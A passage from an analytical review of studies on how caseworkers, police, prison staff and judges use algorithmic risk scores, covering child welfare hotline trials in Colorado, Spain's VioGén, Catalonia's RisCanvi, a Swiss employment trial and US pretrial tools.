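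The second part is harder to accept. When the score was available, high-risk reports moved 8.5 points in the opposite direction from very-low-risk ones, a statistically significant difference. Teams may therefore have followed the score at both ends of the scale. The column for reports where the team used the score shows no such increase, but that comparison is weaker because use was optional, and teams may have consulted the score only when they were already unsure what to do.

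The county responds to screened-in reports with either a formal investigation or a lighter family assessment, which requires no formal finding against anyone. For low-risk reports, family assessments fell by 6.5 points when the tool was available, while formal investigations rose by 2.5, though the rise could be due to chance. These estimates seem to conflict with the abstract's claim that the tool moved families towards family assessments.

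A more basic problem is that the researchers could not compare morning and afternoon sessions before the launch, because the county's timestamps were unreliable. In the abstract they describe the design as difference-in-differences, the method Stevenson and Doleac used in Virginia, but they acknowledge in the discussion section that they could not produce a standard difference-in-differences estimate without that comparison.

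After the launch, morning teams screened in 48% of reports and afternoon teams screened in 37%. The table shows what this gap would mean under two hypothetical histories.

| Before launch, morning | Before launch, afternoon | Gap before | Gap after | Apparent effect of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 37% | 15 points | 11 points | −4 points |
| 44% | 37% | 7 points | 11 points | +4 points |

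The researchers tried to make up for the missing labels by controlling for the supervisor, the date and the facts of the case. These controls help with differences that the county recorded. They can't remove a difference in how urgent the morning's reports were, for example, if only the caller's account showed it.

### Fading effects and the colour red

Haim and Vaithianathan report that the effects were strongest in the first months and then weakened, much as judges in Kentucky drifted back towards their earlier practice. Their paper gives no estimates for separate periods, so it is unclear how large or how quick the decline was. Teams kept opening the score and, if anything, did so more often over time.

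The effect may have faded because teams kept reading the score out but stopped giving it weight, or because the score became less accurate as reporting patterns changed after the pandemic. Caseworkers may also have learned from the scores and applied those lessons in the afternoon too, as Dane County's commissioner may have done in cases without a printout. The gap between the sessions would then shrink even though the tool had permanently changed decisions. The researchers mention learning as a possible reason for the fading, but elsewhere argue that caseworkers saw too few scores to learn much from them.

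A caseworker who joined three morning sessions a month would discuss at most 12 reports with a score, while Allegheny's screeners, who handled reports as their regular job, had far more chances to see where their tool went wrong. Haim and Vaithianathan suspect that less experienced caseworkers relied on the score more, but did not test this.

The western county displayed each score with a category and a colour, from green for very low to red for very high. The researchers compared reports just above and just below each boundary, as Albright did in Kentucky. Reports just over the boundary from orange to red were more likely to lead to an investigation. Most other boundaries made no difference, though reports just above the boundary between "very low" and "low" were unexpectedly less likely to be screened in than those just below it. The effect of red fits the Douglas County transcripts, in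 which teams paid attention to extreme scores but little to middling ones.

Vaithianathan led the team that built the AFST, and her research centre helped to build the tools in both Colorado counties, so she has an interest in favourable results. That interest is less of a concern for the finding of modest and fading effects, which does little to promote the tools, than for the claim that a policy based on the score would have outperformed the workers. The evidence for that claim is that the score predicted removals better than the teams' decisions did. But teams deciding whether to investigate are not forecasting removal, and they must investigate some allegations whatever the family's history.

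### A trial that followed children to hospital

Grimon and Mills conducted the strongest of the three studies. Their trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022, and the figures here come from the February 2026 revision of their paper. The trial randomised households instead of meetings, so if a family's first report in the trial came without a score, its later reports did too. This avoided the problem in Douglas County. Teams knew about the trial and looked up every report in the tool, but the tool showed no score for half of the families.

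The analysis covers 4,681 children. It leaves out about a third of those randomised, mostly because a sibling was already in the trial, the child had appeared in a pilot or the report did not go to an ordinary team. The researchers also dropped 238 children because a coding error had overwritten their group assignments. The remaining children in the two groups had similar recorded characteristics, including earlier hospital visits.

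Most studies of hotlines measure decisions, further reports, or removals, which the agency or its callers influence. Grimon and Mills instead used statewide hospital records to count six kinds of visit that can indicate abuse or neglect, starting 30 days after the report. In the table, one visit can count in more than one row, and the last column shows the range of changes that would fit the data.

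| Type of visit | Visits per 100 children, no score | Change with score | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent or emergency | 54.3 | −6.9 | −15.3 to +1.5 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −3.4 | −7.1 to +0.3 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −1.6 | −4.9 to +1.7 |
| Drugs or alcohol | 7.9 | −3.4 | −6.9 to +0.1 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.2 to +0.2 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 1.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 to +0.5 |

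Injury visits fell by 21%, the result highlighted in the abstract. All six estimates point towards less harm, but none is statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers' main measure, an index that combines the six on a common scale, fell by 0.05 standard deviations. This change is small compared with how much children differ from one another, and it is just significant (p = 0.046). The true effect could be twice as large or close to zero.

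Much of the benefit appears to come from a few children with very frequent hospital visits. The score reduced the number of children in the worst 1% of the index by about 20. If those children would otherwise have been 5 standard deviations above the average, their improvement alone could account for most of the 0.05 benefit. Preventing severe harm to 20 children would be well worth the cost of the tool, but a result that depends on so few children could easily differ in a second trial. The researchers' published plan also did not include the comparison of the worst 1%.

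Measures from the agency's own records did not clearly improve. The number of further reports fell by about 5%, which could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect a realistic change in removals.

### How firm is the evidence on disparities?

Without the score, Hispanic children, girls and children from low-income families had significantly worse results on the hospital index than other children. Black children's results also looked worse, but too few took part to be sure. With the score, these gaps were 50% to 80% smaller, but the reductions are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier drafts reported that the reductions were highly significant when tested jointly, but Grimon and Mills have since traced that result to an error in how the software combined the four comparisons.

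The trial also suggests that the score narrowed the racial gap in investigations among children with below-median scores. In this group, teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate if the child was Black, while teams with the score investigated at similar rates regardless of race. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups behind this comparison may have had as few as 23 children. Across all score levels, the estimated fall in investigations of Black children was 13 percentage points, but this estimate was imprecise.

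The earlier finding that larger teams reduced disparities more is also tentative, because the county did not assign team sizes at random. Larger teams may have met on days with different cases or more experienced staff. The researchers had no demographic information about the workers, so they could not tell which kinds of people used the score well.

### Better decisions without following the score

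Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of cases where they could see it. Yet they did not conduct more investigations overall, and they were no more likely than before to investigate children with high scores. Their decisions had almost no relationship to the score, with or without the tool.

Grimon and Mills argue that teams instead made better choices among children with similar scores. In an invented example, a county receives 100 reports with a score of 15, and its teams investigate 30 of them whether or not they see the score. When they see it, they choose a different 30 that includes more of the children in danger, so children's outcomes improve without a change in the investigation rate.

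The better evidence for this comes from the investigators, who did not see the scores. They recorded injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score and 6% when it had not. A group of children that happened to be healthier would not produce that pattern. The children whose reports were closed also did better later on the hospital index when teams had the score, but that result is not really independent of the main one. If the group with scores had happened to include fewer children who were heading for hospital, both figures would have improved without any help from the tool.

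The researchers argue that the score helped by summarising a long and disorganised history, which let the team concentrate on what had changed. To check this, they analysed teams' meeting notes. When teams had a score, they were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody in their notes, and about 4 points more likely to use words about time, such as "prior" or "new". The reduction in harm was also concentrated in the more difficult cases, where the team expressed uncertainty in its notes, the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes or the child had recently been in hospital.

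This evidence is only suggestive. A statistical model that classified the notes by topic was only slightly better than chance at identifying which teams had seen a score, with an AUC of about 0.55. Grimon and Mills also acknowledge that a number on the screen, whatever its value, might have reminded teams to think about the family's history.

The researchers estimated what would have happened if the county had relied on the tool alone and investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the tool, this would have done no better than teams with the score. The county would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than teams without the score did. Forcing teams to investigate the highest scores would probably have added little, because children whose reports were closed by teams who could see a score of 20 did not go on to suffer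 much more harm than average.

### Why only one study found a clear benefit

The results conflict less than they appear to. If Grimon and Mills had looked only at how often teams investigated, as Haim and Vaithianathan mainly did, they would have concluded that the tool did almost nothing. Eiermann and colleagues could tell from transcripts when a team reversed a decision after seeing a score, but not whether knowing that a score was coming had affected the discussion before it. Neither they nor Haim and Vaithianathan had hospital records, so they could have missed benefits to children in those counties.

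Chance may also account for some of the difference. The Douglas County trial was too small to detect a modest improvement in children's lives. The hospital trial could detect a sizeable one, but its result only just reached significance, and such estimates are often too high. The true reduction in injuries may well be less than 21%, which would bring the two trials' results closer together.

The teams' existing knowledge probably doesn't explain this, because in both Colorado counties they could open nearly all the records that the score summarised. The display doesn't explain much either. Both tools showed a number from 1 to 20 beside the probability of removal, and in both counties workers talked about the number and ignored the probability.

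However, the teams saw the score at different points. In Douglas County, the team looked at the score after reaching a first decision, so it could only confirm or challenge that decision. People who have just agreed on something readily find reasons to keep it. In the hospital trial, someone read out the score after the team had gone through the report but before it discussed what to do, so a high score could lead members to ask questions while they were still forming opinions.

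The workers in the hospital trial also seem to have understood their tool better. Before the trial began, they practised on example cases. In one, a child had no history but there was a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which the law required them to investigate whatever the score. At the end of the trial, supervisors still remembered that the score covered only the family's past.

A team that sees the score early may fix on the number and look less carefully at the report. Douglas County's order guards against that but may make the score useless. A county could compare the two orders by randomly assigning households to have their score read before or after the team's first discussion, then following the children through hospital records.

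## Spain and Switzerland: staff who rarely change the rating and staff who ignored it

The child welfare teams received a finished score that a computer had calculated from old records. Spanish police officers who deal with partner violence help to produce the rating, because it depends on the answers they enter, and they reportedly leave it unchanged about 95% of the time. In a Swiss trial, job-placement caseworkers who received a finished recommendation chose the recommended option no more often than colleagues who never saw it. Only the Swiss trial measured how much the tool influenced decisions, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

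### VioGén: police who can raise a rating but not lower it

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in July 2007 to assess the danger to women who report violence by a male partner or former partner. By January 2025 police had made more than 7.1 million assessments, covering about 831,500 women, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the order that sets out the current rules.

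Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) describes how the version introduced in 2019 worked. When a woman made a complaint, an officer marked each of 35 risk indicators, such as death threats or the use of a weapon, as present or absent. The system added up weighted points and assigned one of five levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". The level determined what protection the woman received and how soon police had to reassess her case, which ranged from 72 hours at the extreme level to 60 days at the low level. Officers could raise the rating if they believed she was in more danger than it suggested, but they could not lower it.

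The 95% figure comes from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, which both Eticas and AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) cite. Spanish officials gave the New York Times about the same figure a decade later for an investigation that The Star reprinted as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The officials may have been repeating the old study, and the figure usually appears without the number of assessments behind it. After the 2014 study, the ministry revised the assessment protocol in 2016, 2019 and 2025.

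Eticas at one point restates the finding that 95% of ratings were left unchanged as a claim about "95% of police officers", which is different. Suppose 100 officers make 20 assessments each and change 100 of the 2,000 ratings. Every officer may have changed one, or five officers may have changed all of theirs and the other 95 none. Both cases leave 95% of ratings unchanged, but in the second, 95% of officers also never changed a rating.

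Leaving a low rating unchanged can be a fatal mistake. In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom police had assessed, the New York Times found that VioGén had rated 55 (56%) at negligible or low risk. But those two levels covered 87% of the 69,469 active cases in 2021, so the women who were killed had higher ratings more often than women in the system generally. The tool seems to have had some ability to identify danger, but far too little to rely on alone. The count doesn't show how often an officer had good reason to raise the rating.

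Spanish police have used a new platform, VioGén-2, since October 2024 (Ministry of Territorial Policy, *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure*, 2025). The accompanying protocol took effect on 30 June 2025. It abolishes the "unappreciated" level and keeps the other four, according to the trade union CCOO. That level held 45% of active cases in 2021, so the change is large. The 95% figure describes a much older version, and officers may not treat the new ratings the same way.

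### RisCanvi: regular ratings in Catalan prisons

Catalonia introduced RisCanvi in its prisons in 2009. Staff use it to rate how likely an inmate is to commit a violent crime after release, to harm themselves, to be violent in prison, and to escape or fail to return from leave, according to Eticas' *e-Riscanvi*. Karimi-Haghighi and Castillo (2021) report that the protocol calls for a new assessment every six months.

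About 750 people use RisCanvi daily, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. Justice professionals make the final decision and can disagree with the algorithm, but their evaluations seem to match its rating in the great majority of cases. Eticas likewise says staff mostly seem to accept the rating by default. These are general impressions rather than measured rates, so they can't be compared with VioGén's 95%.

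Agreement rates also cover only inmates who have a rating. According to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025), 5,785 (79%) of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time of the incident, because staff had not done one or it had expired.

Euronews (2024) reported that the firm Dribia audited RisCanvi using Catalan justice ministry data from 2015 to 2020. Dribia found no "serious discriminatory biases" by age, gender or nationality, but it found that RisCanvi failed to detect that inmates under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend. A professional who knew such an inmate could improve on the rating, and routinely accepting it would do harm.

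In *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022), volunteers and professionals predicted whether people released from prison would be back within two years. They predicted more accurately with help from a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. However, their predictions had no consequences for anyone, and prison staff may behave differently when they could be criticized for a mistake.

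RisCanvi began to distinguish between types of reoffending in 2016. In February 2025, Ara reported that the Catalan government would update the algorithm that year. The audit and the incident figures describe the system before that update.

### Why near-total agreement is hard to interpret

Eticas argues that police who almost never change VioGén's rating are delegating the decision to it. That may be true of many officers, but how often they agree with the rating doesn't measure how much it influenced them. The Spanish figure also has problems because of how officers produce and change the ratings.

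An officer can influence the rating through the answers they enter, before any decision to override it. In the version of VioGén before the 2019 revision, a case needed more than 21.9 points to count as medium risk, and a mental disorder in the aggressor added 3 points. If an officer marked a suspected disorder as present in a case that otherwise had 20 points, the total rose to 23 and the rating changed from low to medium. The table shows three invented officers who each believe that a woman is at medium risk, although the facts they can confirm give a low rating.

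| Officer | What the officer does | Final rating | How the records count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Enters the confirmed facts and accepts the rating | Low | Agreement |
| B | Enters the confirmed facts and raises the rating | Medium | Change |
| C | Also marks the suspected disorder as present | Medium | Agreement |

Officer A, who gave up their own judgment, and Officer C, who imposed theirs, both appear in the records as agreeing with the tool. Officer C is not necessarily dishonest. Many questions about jealousy, harassment or mental health have no clear answer, and an officer who is worried about a woman may answer them differently from one who is not.

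The ban on lowering a rating also hides disagreement. Suppose officers think that 10 of every 100 ratings are too high and 5 are too low. They can raise the 5 but can't lower the 10, so the records show 95% agreement even though the officers agreed with only 85 ratings.

Fear of blame may also lead staff to leave a rating alone. If an officer accepts a low rating and the man attacks again, the officer can blame the system, and Eticas found it unclear who is responsible for the final level. An officer who raises the rating is personally responsible for committing police time that other women may need. In a prison, a professional who judged an inmate safer than RisCanvi did would find it hard to defend that judgment if the inmate then attacked someone. This explanation is inferred from how the systems work and, like Albright's account of Kentucky's judges, is untested.

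Officers may also accept the ratings because they have found them reliable. Juan José López-Ossorio, a psychologist who has worked on VioGén since its early stages and so has an interest in that explanation, told ABC News in Australia that officers who have used the tool a lot tend to trust it. Workload may also matter. Eticas cites research from 2020 suggesting that officers relied more on the automatic rating when the pandemic gave them more work.

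To tell these explanations apart, the ministry could ask a random sample of officers to record their own rating before they see VioGén's, and have a second officer complete the form independently for some of the same cases. If the first officer's answers consistently produced a rating closer to that officer's own view than the second officer's did, the way officers fill in the form would be partly taking the place of overrides.

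### Completing the form without using the tool

*Practitioner Compliance With Risk/Needs Assessment Tools* (Miller and Maloney, 2013) used a national survey of frontline community corrections staff in the United States, such as probation and parole officers, who supervise people serving sentences outside prison. It focused on staff whose agencies required them to complete a risk assessment tool and base decisions on it. Most said they filled in the form, but they did not always follow the result.

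The researchers then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups according to the pattern of their answers. They found two broad kinds of tool user:

- "Substantive" compliers, about half of the group, completed the tool carefully and honestly and tended to use it in their decisions.
- "Formal" compliers, the rest, filled in the form but often made decisions that did not correspond to the result. Some even manipulated the information they entered.

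An agency that checked only whether staff had completed the form would count both groups as complying. It could find some of the staff who complied only formally by comparing their decisions with the tool's results. But it would miss those who had adjusted their answers to get the result they wanted, so decisions and results could agree most often in an office where staff trusted the tool least.

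Staff who believed in the tools were more likely to be substantive compliers. Other factors that helped explain the pattern were monitoring, training, whether staff thought their agency treated people fairly, and how much confidence the agency expressed in the tool. The survey can't show what caused what. Good training might win staff over, or staff who already liked the tool might get more from the training.

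The half-and-half split is more than a decade old and depends on what people were willing to admit, so the true share of formal compliers may have been higher. It also can't be applied to Spanish police, who have different duties and a different tool. But it shows that formal compliance is common enough to matter. Miller and Maloney later surveyed juvenile probation officers across one state for *Facilitators of Practitioner Adherence to a Risk/Need Assessment Tool* (2020) and treated the quality and consistency of the completed forms as an outcome in its own right. Evaluations of VioGén and RisCanvi would benefit from the same measure.

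### The Swiss caseworkers who ignored the suggestions

*Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) reports a randomised trial that avoided most of these problems because caseworkers did not fill in a form to produce the recommendation. The trial ran in 21 Swiss employment offices from May or June to December 2005. Caseworkers there decide whether an unemployed person should attend a course or a subsidised work programme, and the person can lose benefits for refusing.

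The tool used records of about 460,000 earlier jobseekers to predict how many months of stable employment a client would have in the next year under each option. In one example, it predicted 6.7 months with no programme for now, 6.1 with computer training and 2.7 with a job-search course. The screen showed the best options in green and the worst in red. The researchers advised caseworkers to choose a green option, with a slight preference for the highest number. The tool therefore estimated the result of each decision, as Imai and colleagues want courts to do, and not just the client's chance of remaining unemployed.

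The researchers randomly gave 146 caseworkers access to the predictions and withheld them from 137 others in the same offices. They also calculated predictions for the second group's clients but showed them to no one. If they had randomised clients instead, a caseworker could have applied what they learned from one client's predictions to clients whose predictions were withheld, as Dane County's commissioner may have done. The table shows how often the first programme assigned within 90 days matched the tool's advice. Clients assigned no programme in that time are counted as "no programme".

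| What the client received | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The option with the highest prediction | 12% | 12% |
| Any option in the best group | 29% | 29% |

These figures cover about 31,500 clients and leave out Geneva, where caseworkers almost never opened the predictions. Caseworkers choosing at random from the six or seven options would have matched the top suggestion about 14% to 17% of the time. Allowing caseworkers more than a year to act on the advice also revealed no difference.

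Caseworkers with access opened the predictions for only 37% of clients, and 21 of the 142 who had any clients never opened one. Low use was not the whole explanation, because the researchers also used the random assignment to estimate the effect of opening a prediction and again found no significant change in how often the choice matched the advice. Clients' employment showed no clear change, as one would expect if caseworkers chose programmes the same way as before.

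Behncke and colleagues could rule out that caseworkers already agreed with the tool, because the choices made without it were very different from its advice. They offer two main explanations for why caseworkers ignored it. Caseworkers may have been confident that their own judgment was better, like the judges in Virginia and Pennsylvania who disregarded risk assessments. Or they may have resisted the tool because it would threaten their independence if the government later made it binding. Canadian staff had objected to a similar system because they feared losing their jobs, and Canada abandoned it before anyone used it in the field.

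Many caseworkers also had broader goals than the months in work that the tool predicted. In a separate survey, about 40% of Swiss caseworkers said their main goal for low-skilled clients was to improve the client's personal situation. Another 35% chose lasting reintegration into work, and 25% chose rapid reintegration. A caseworker might send a discouraged client on a course for reasons other than increasing the client's months in work.

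Caseworkers' recorded characteristics, mainly age and gender, had no consistent relationship with whether they opened the predictions. They were more likely to look when a client had been unemployed repeatedly, and they looked less often as the trial went on. The researchers had excluded caseworkers who said beforehand that they would not take part, so those who remained were probably more willing than average. In 2025 Liu and colleagues still cited the trial as an example of staff largely ignoring a tool's recommendations.

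Differences in procedure may partly explain why Spanish and Swiss staff responded differently to their tools. A Spanish officer had to complete the form, and the resulting risk level automatically set the protection measures unless the officer raised it. A Swiss caseworker had to log in to a separate website to see the advice, then take a further step to act on it. An officer who did nothing therefore accepted the rating, while a caseworker who did nothing usually went against the advice. The two groups also had different jobs and made different decisions, so comparing them can't show how much the procedure mattered.

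Because caseworkers did not follow the suggestions, the trial could not test how good the suggestions were. Behncke and colleagues propose paying caseworkers to follow them during a pilot. This could show whether clients found work sooner when they got the suggested programme, though the agreement rate would not measure whether staff trusted the tool.

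## Which workforce characteristics explain the differences

The table lists the main cases so far. Its last two columns are not comparable, because a rate of agreement or use describes what people did when they had the tool, while an effect is a change that researchers attribute to it. Effects are in percentage points, except for Douglas County's, which is a count.

| Place | Who decides | Alone or in a team | What a departure needs | Agreement or use | Effect |
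|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, 2011 law | Judge | Alone | A brief reason | – | 15 more released without money bail |
| Virginia, nonviolent scale | Judge | Alone | No reason, within the guidelines | 44% of people recommended for diversion got it | 6 fewer jailed or imprisoned at the cut-off |
| Pennsylvania, sentencing | Judge | Alone | Nothing | 2 of 15 judges regularly consulted it | – |
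| Mid-Atlantic city, bail | Judge | Alone | – | 82% agreement | 14 fewer released at the cut-off |
| Dane County, PSA | Mostly one commissioner | Alone | – | 75.5% agreement | 6 more in agreement |
| Utah, PSA | Judge | Alone | – | 48.3% agreement | 6 more in agreement |
| Allegheny County, AFST | Call worker | With a supervisor | Supervisor's approval, for the highest scores | 66% of reports with the mandatory label investigated | 24 more between high and lower scores |
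| Douglas County | Caseworkers | Team | Nothing | – | 2 decisions changed in filmed meetings |
| Second Colorado county | Caseworkers | Team | Nothing | Score written down in at least 73% of cases | No clear change in investigations |
| Western county | Caseworkers | Team | Nothing | – | 8.5 more between high and very low risk |
| Spain, VioGén | Police officer | Alone | Officers can raise a rating but not lower it | About 95% of ratings unchanged | – |
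| Switzerland | Job-placement caseworker | Alone | Nothing | 29% of clients got a recommended option | No change |

For the two hotline rows with figures, the effect is how much the gap in investigation rates between higher- and lower-scoring reports grew. So even within the last column, some figures measure changes in decisions and others measure changes in agreement.

### Two systematic reviews

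*Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention, Post-Conviction Placements* (Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues, 2019) gathered 22 studies covering about 1.4 million people accused or convicted of crimes. "Placement" here means detention, prison or another restrictive setting. Pooling many sites could help show which conditions matter, but 17 of the studies compared the periods before and after an agency adopted a tool, and only one used random assignment.

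| Outcome | Pooled odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any placement | 0.63 | 0.48 to 0.82 |
| Any placement, without studies at serious risk of bias | 0.70 | 0.44 to 1.10 |
| Pretrial detention | 0.52 | 0.36 to 0.75 |
| Placement after sentencing | 0.86 | 0.59 to 1.26 |
| Any reoffending | 0.85 | 0.73 to 0.97 |
| Any reoffending, without studies at serious risk of bias | 0.90 | 0.79 to 1.02 |

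An odds ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common with the tool. The review describes 0.63 as meaning that people were 63% as likely to get a placement, but 0.63 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If half of a group would be detained without a tool, an odds ratio of 0.63 implies that 39% would be detained with it, which is 77% as many.

The reviewers rated 13 of the 22 studies as having a serious risk of bias. Many did not account for differences between the people assessed before and after the tool was introduced, or for incarceration rates that were already falling. In seven, other reforms began at the same time as the tool. Without the 13 studies, neither the fall in placements nor the fall in reoffending is statistically significant. Ten of the 16 remaining placement estimates come from two studies led by Gina Vincent, who co-authored the review but did not rate them.

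The results also varied far more than chance would produce. In one Oregon county, youth detention fell from 18% to 9% after the county began using the tool. In an Ohio study of the PSA, pretrial detention rose from 17% to 23%. Workforce differences might explain some of this variation, but the review does not test that. It records who filled in most of the tools, such as detention staff, probation officers or detectives, and discusses whether they completed the assessments and whether judges accepted them, but it does not compare results by experience, turnover or workload.

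Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent (2024), in *Disparate Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments*, updated the evidence on race with 21 articles, all from the United States. They considered the studies too different to pool, so they counted results. Ten articles found that tools neither created nor worsened racial disparities, eight found that tools reduced them, and three found harm. In one of those three, white probationers received the harsher treatment.

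Counting articles gives a small study the same weight as a large one, and the ten may include studies too small to detect a change. The reviewers rated only six articles as strong, seven as moderate and eight as weak. Their classification is also debatable in places. They counted Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 paper on Virginia among the three articles reporting harm, though it found no clear statewide change in the racial gap.

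The information that Lawson and her or his colleagues would need on staff is missing too.

The reviewers recorded each article's tool, sample and outcomes, but not the experience or working conditions of the people who used the tool. Yet UMass Chan Medical School's *Bringing Data to the Debate on Risk Assessments* (2024), a brief on the same review, suggests that some tools made no difference because judges never received the results or did not use them. In 2026, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi still found large gaps in research on how responses vary from judge to judge.

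### Grading the explanations

The evidence on the workforce therefore has to come from individual evaluations. Comparisons of people within one workplace give stronger evidence, because colleagues share a tool, a set of rules and roughly the same cases. Following the same people as one condition changes gives stronger evidence still. In the table, "very weak" means that the evidence comes only from comparing one workplace with another.

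| Explanation | Main comparison | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to blame | The same judges near an election and at other times | Moderate |
| Experience before the tool | New and long-serving screeners at one hotline | Weak |
| Frequency of the task | Temporary and regular screeners at one hotline | Weak |
| Supervision | Reports with and without a mandatory label at one hotline | Weak |
| Workload | Busier and quieter periods at one hotline | Weak |
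| Profession and status | Judges with caseworkers elsewhere | Very weak |
| Access to other information | Courts with different procedures | Very weak |

In Allegheny County, the decisions of screeners hired after the tool's launch tracked the score slightly more closely than those of screeners who had learned the job without it, but the timing of their cases could explain the difference. The studies of judges measured years on the bench, not whether judges had learned the job without a score. Kentucky's courts had used scores since 1976, so few of the judges who responded to the 2011 law could have learned to set bail before then. None of the evaluations in the opening table estimates the effect of turnover.

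Judges have more prestige and independence than caseworkers, so they might be expected to override more.

The effects don't follow that pattern. Kentucky's judges changed their decisions considerably after the 2011 law, while Swiss caseworkers ignored their tool. Within courts, some evidence suggests that judges' earlier careers matter. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges who had been police officers tended to do worse relative to the algorithm, and in the RAND study, previous occupation helped predict how often judges followed release recommendations. But neither result shows what difference it makes to be a judge rather than a caseworker.

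In Allegheny, temporary screeners' decisions tracked the score less closely than those of the newer regular staff. The temporary screeners may have seen scores too rarely to get into the habit of using them. They may also have had different training or different cases.

### The officers who prepare the score

Supervision and blame also affect people who handle the score before a judge sees it. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work and observed eight jurisdictions. She concentrated on Virginia, where 35 local agencies use the same pretrial tool, which is different from the state's sentencing scale. Officers there interview defendants in jail, calculate the score and send the court a report with a recommendation.

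Even colleagues in one office calculated the score differently. One officer counted defendants as employed if they worked 20 hours a week, while another required 30 and excluded odd jobs. A third officer admitted that when a defendant's score was close to a cutoff, they checked whether changing the answers on employment and drug use would alter the recommendation. If the officer did change them, a judge who followed the new recommendation would appear to agree with the tool, as with formal compliance.

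Officers could also override the recommendation openly, and they gave Riley several reasons:

- A different idea of safety. The tool predicts missed court dates and new arrests, but some officers thought that a homeless person who used heroin every day would be safer in jail.
- Too little information. One officer was uneasy about releasing someone with no record after a first arrest for arson, and wanted to add a release plan.
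- Public reaction. Some would not recommend release for people charged with child sexual abuse, whatever the score.
- Personal blame. An officer who opposed release in rape cases explained, "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me".

These interviews show why officers intervene, but not how often each reason applies or how many court decisions change as a result.

Virginia's guidelines tell officers to override no more than 15% of recommendations and to justify each override in writing. Some officers get around the limit by describing their concerns in the report without recording an override. For example, an officer who disagrees with 50 of 200 recommendations can override 30 and write warnings about the other 20. The recorded override rate would be 15%, even though the officer disagreed with 25% of the recommendations. Supervision may therefore change how staff express disagreement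 more than how often they disagree.

Kentucky gives officers less discretion, because state-run call centres calculate its PSA scores without an interview. But its officers still write reports on defendants' finances, conduct and history, which can persuade a judge to depart from the recommendation. In the mid-Atlantic city, officers' advice to override similarly influenced decisions.

Training may matter as well as monitoring. Viljoen, Cochrane and Jonnson (2018), in *Do risk assessment tools help manage and reduce risk of violence*, found that tools seemed more useful for managing risk where agencies introduced them carefully and gave staff training and guidelines. Agencies that do this may also be better run in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

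### Blame, information and workload

Exposure to blame is the best-supported explanation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) followed the same judges over time and found that the judges deferred more to recommendations to detain just before competitive elections. The judges' profession and experience barely changed in that time, so neither is likely to explain the shift, although campaigning might have left them less time for each case.

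Fear of blame can raise or lower agreement with the tool. It made these judges follow recommendations to detain, but it made some of Virginia's pretrial officers override recommendations to release. Both responses favoured detention. An agency whose agreement rate rose before an election could not conclude that its staff had come to trust the tool.

Workers can also try to shift blame onto the tool. After prosecutors criticised officers for recommending release, one Virginia agency began stating in every report that the recommendation was automatic and did not reflect anyone's professional opinion.

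The evidence is less clear on whether access to other information matters. Dane County's commissioner heard from lawyers, while Utah's judges had little more than a police statement, yet seeing the PSA raised agreement by about 6 percentage points in both places. Access to other information may have no effect, or some other difference between the courts may have offset it. Allegheny's evidence can't settle the question either, because every screener could open the records.

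The main workload study found fewer investigations when a hotline's county had more open cases. This could be because the county had too few investigators, regardless of what its staff thought of the score. Workload can also prevent a score from being produced. Pretrial officers told Riley they suspected that jail staff falsely reported that defendants had declined interviews, to avoid having to arrange them. Judges may then take the missing score as a sign that the defendant was uncooperative.

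Much of the variation among judges who do the same job remains unexplained, as in Kentucky and the RAND study. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that judges may use different mental shortcuts. They cite a 2001 experiment in which a rule based on only two factors best predicted the bail decisions of about three-quarters of participants. Two judges with similar careers could rely on different facts and so respond differently to the same score.

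### Rival explanations

Some explanations unrelated to the workforce have better evidence, because researchers could compare similar decisions made under different rules or displays. One is the legal force of the score, since Kentucky's 2011 law changed judges' decisions without changing the scoring. Another is how the score is presented, as the effect of the red category in the western county suggests.

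Poor accuracy is a plausible reason for low use, especially in Virginia, where the sentencing scale ranked people only slightly better than chance. If accuracy were decisive, switching to a more accurate tool should change decisions. Viljoen and colleagues describe two switches that did not change placement rates: Kentucky's switch to the PSA, and a switch from a locally made tool to an established one for young offenders. These cases are weak evidence against the accuracy explanation unless the new tools were clearly more accurate. The reviewers found no validation study for four of the 11 pretrial tools in their review.

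Local policy may also determine how much a tool can change decisions. Viljoen and colleagues summarise a study of six juvenile justice sites. Sites that had placed 46–47% of young people away from home or in custody reduced that share to 31–33% after adopting a tool, while a site that had placed 8% increased its share to 21%. The tool may have moved both kinds of site towards a common standard, but unusually high and low rates often move towards the average anyway.

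Political pressure can change the tool as well as how judges use it. After police accused a teenager of killing a British tourist in Florida, in a widely publicised case, courts broadened their criteria for detention and apparently adjusted the tool to match. In Philadelphia, judges overrode their tool more often as the political climate changed. An evaluator who looked only at how often decisions agreed with the tool could see stability in Florida and resistance in Philadelphia, even though detention became easier to justify in Florida and more common in Philadelphia.

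### Why comparing two counties is not enough

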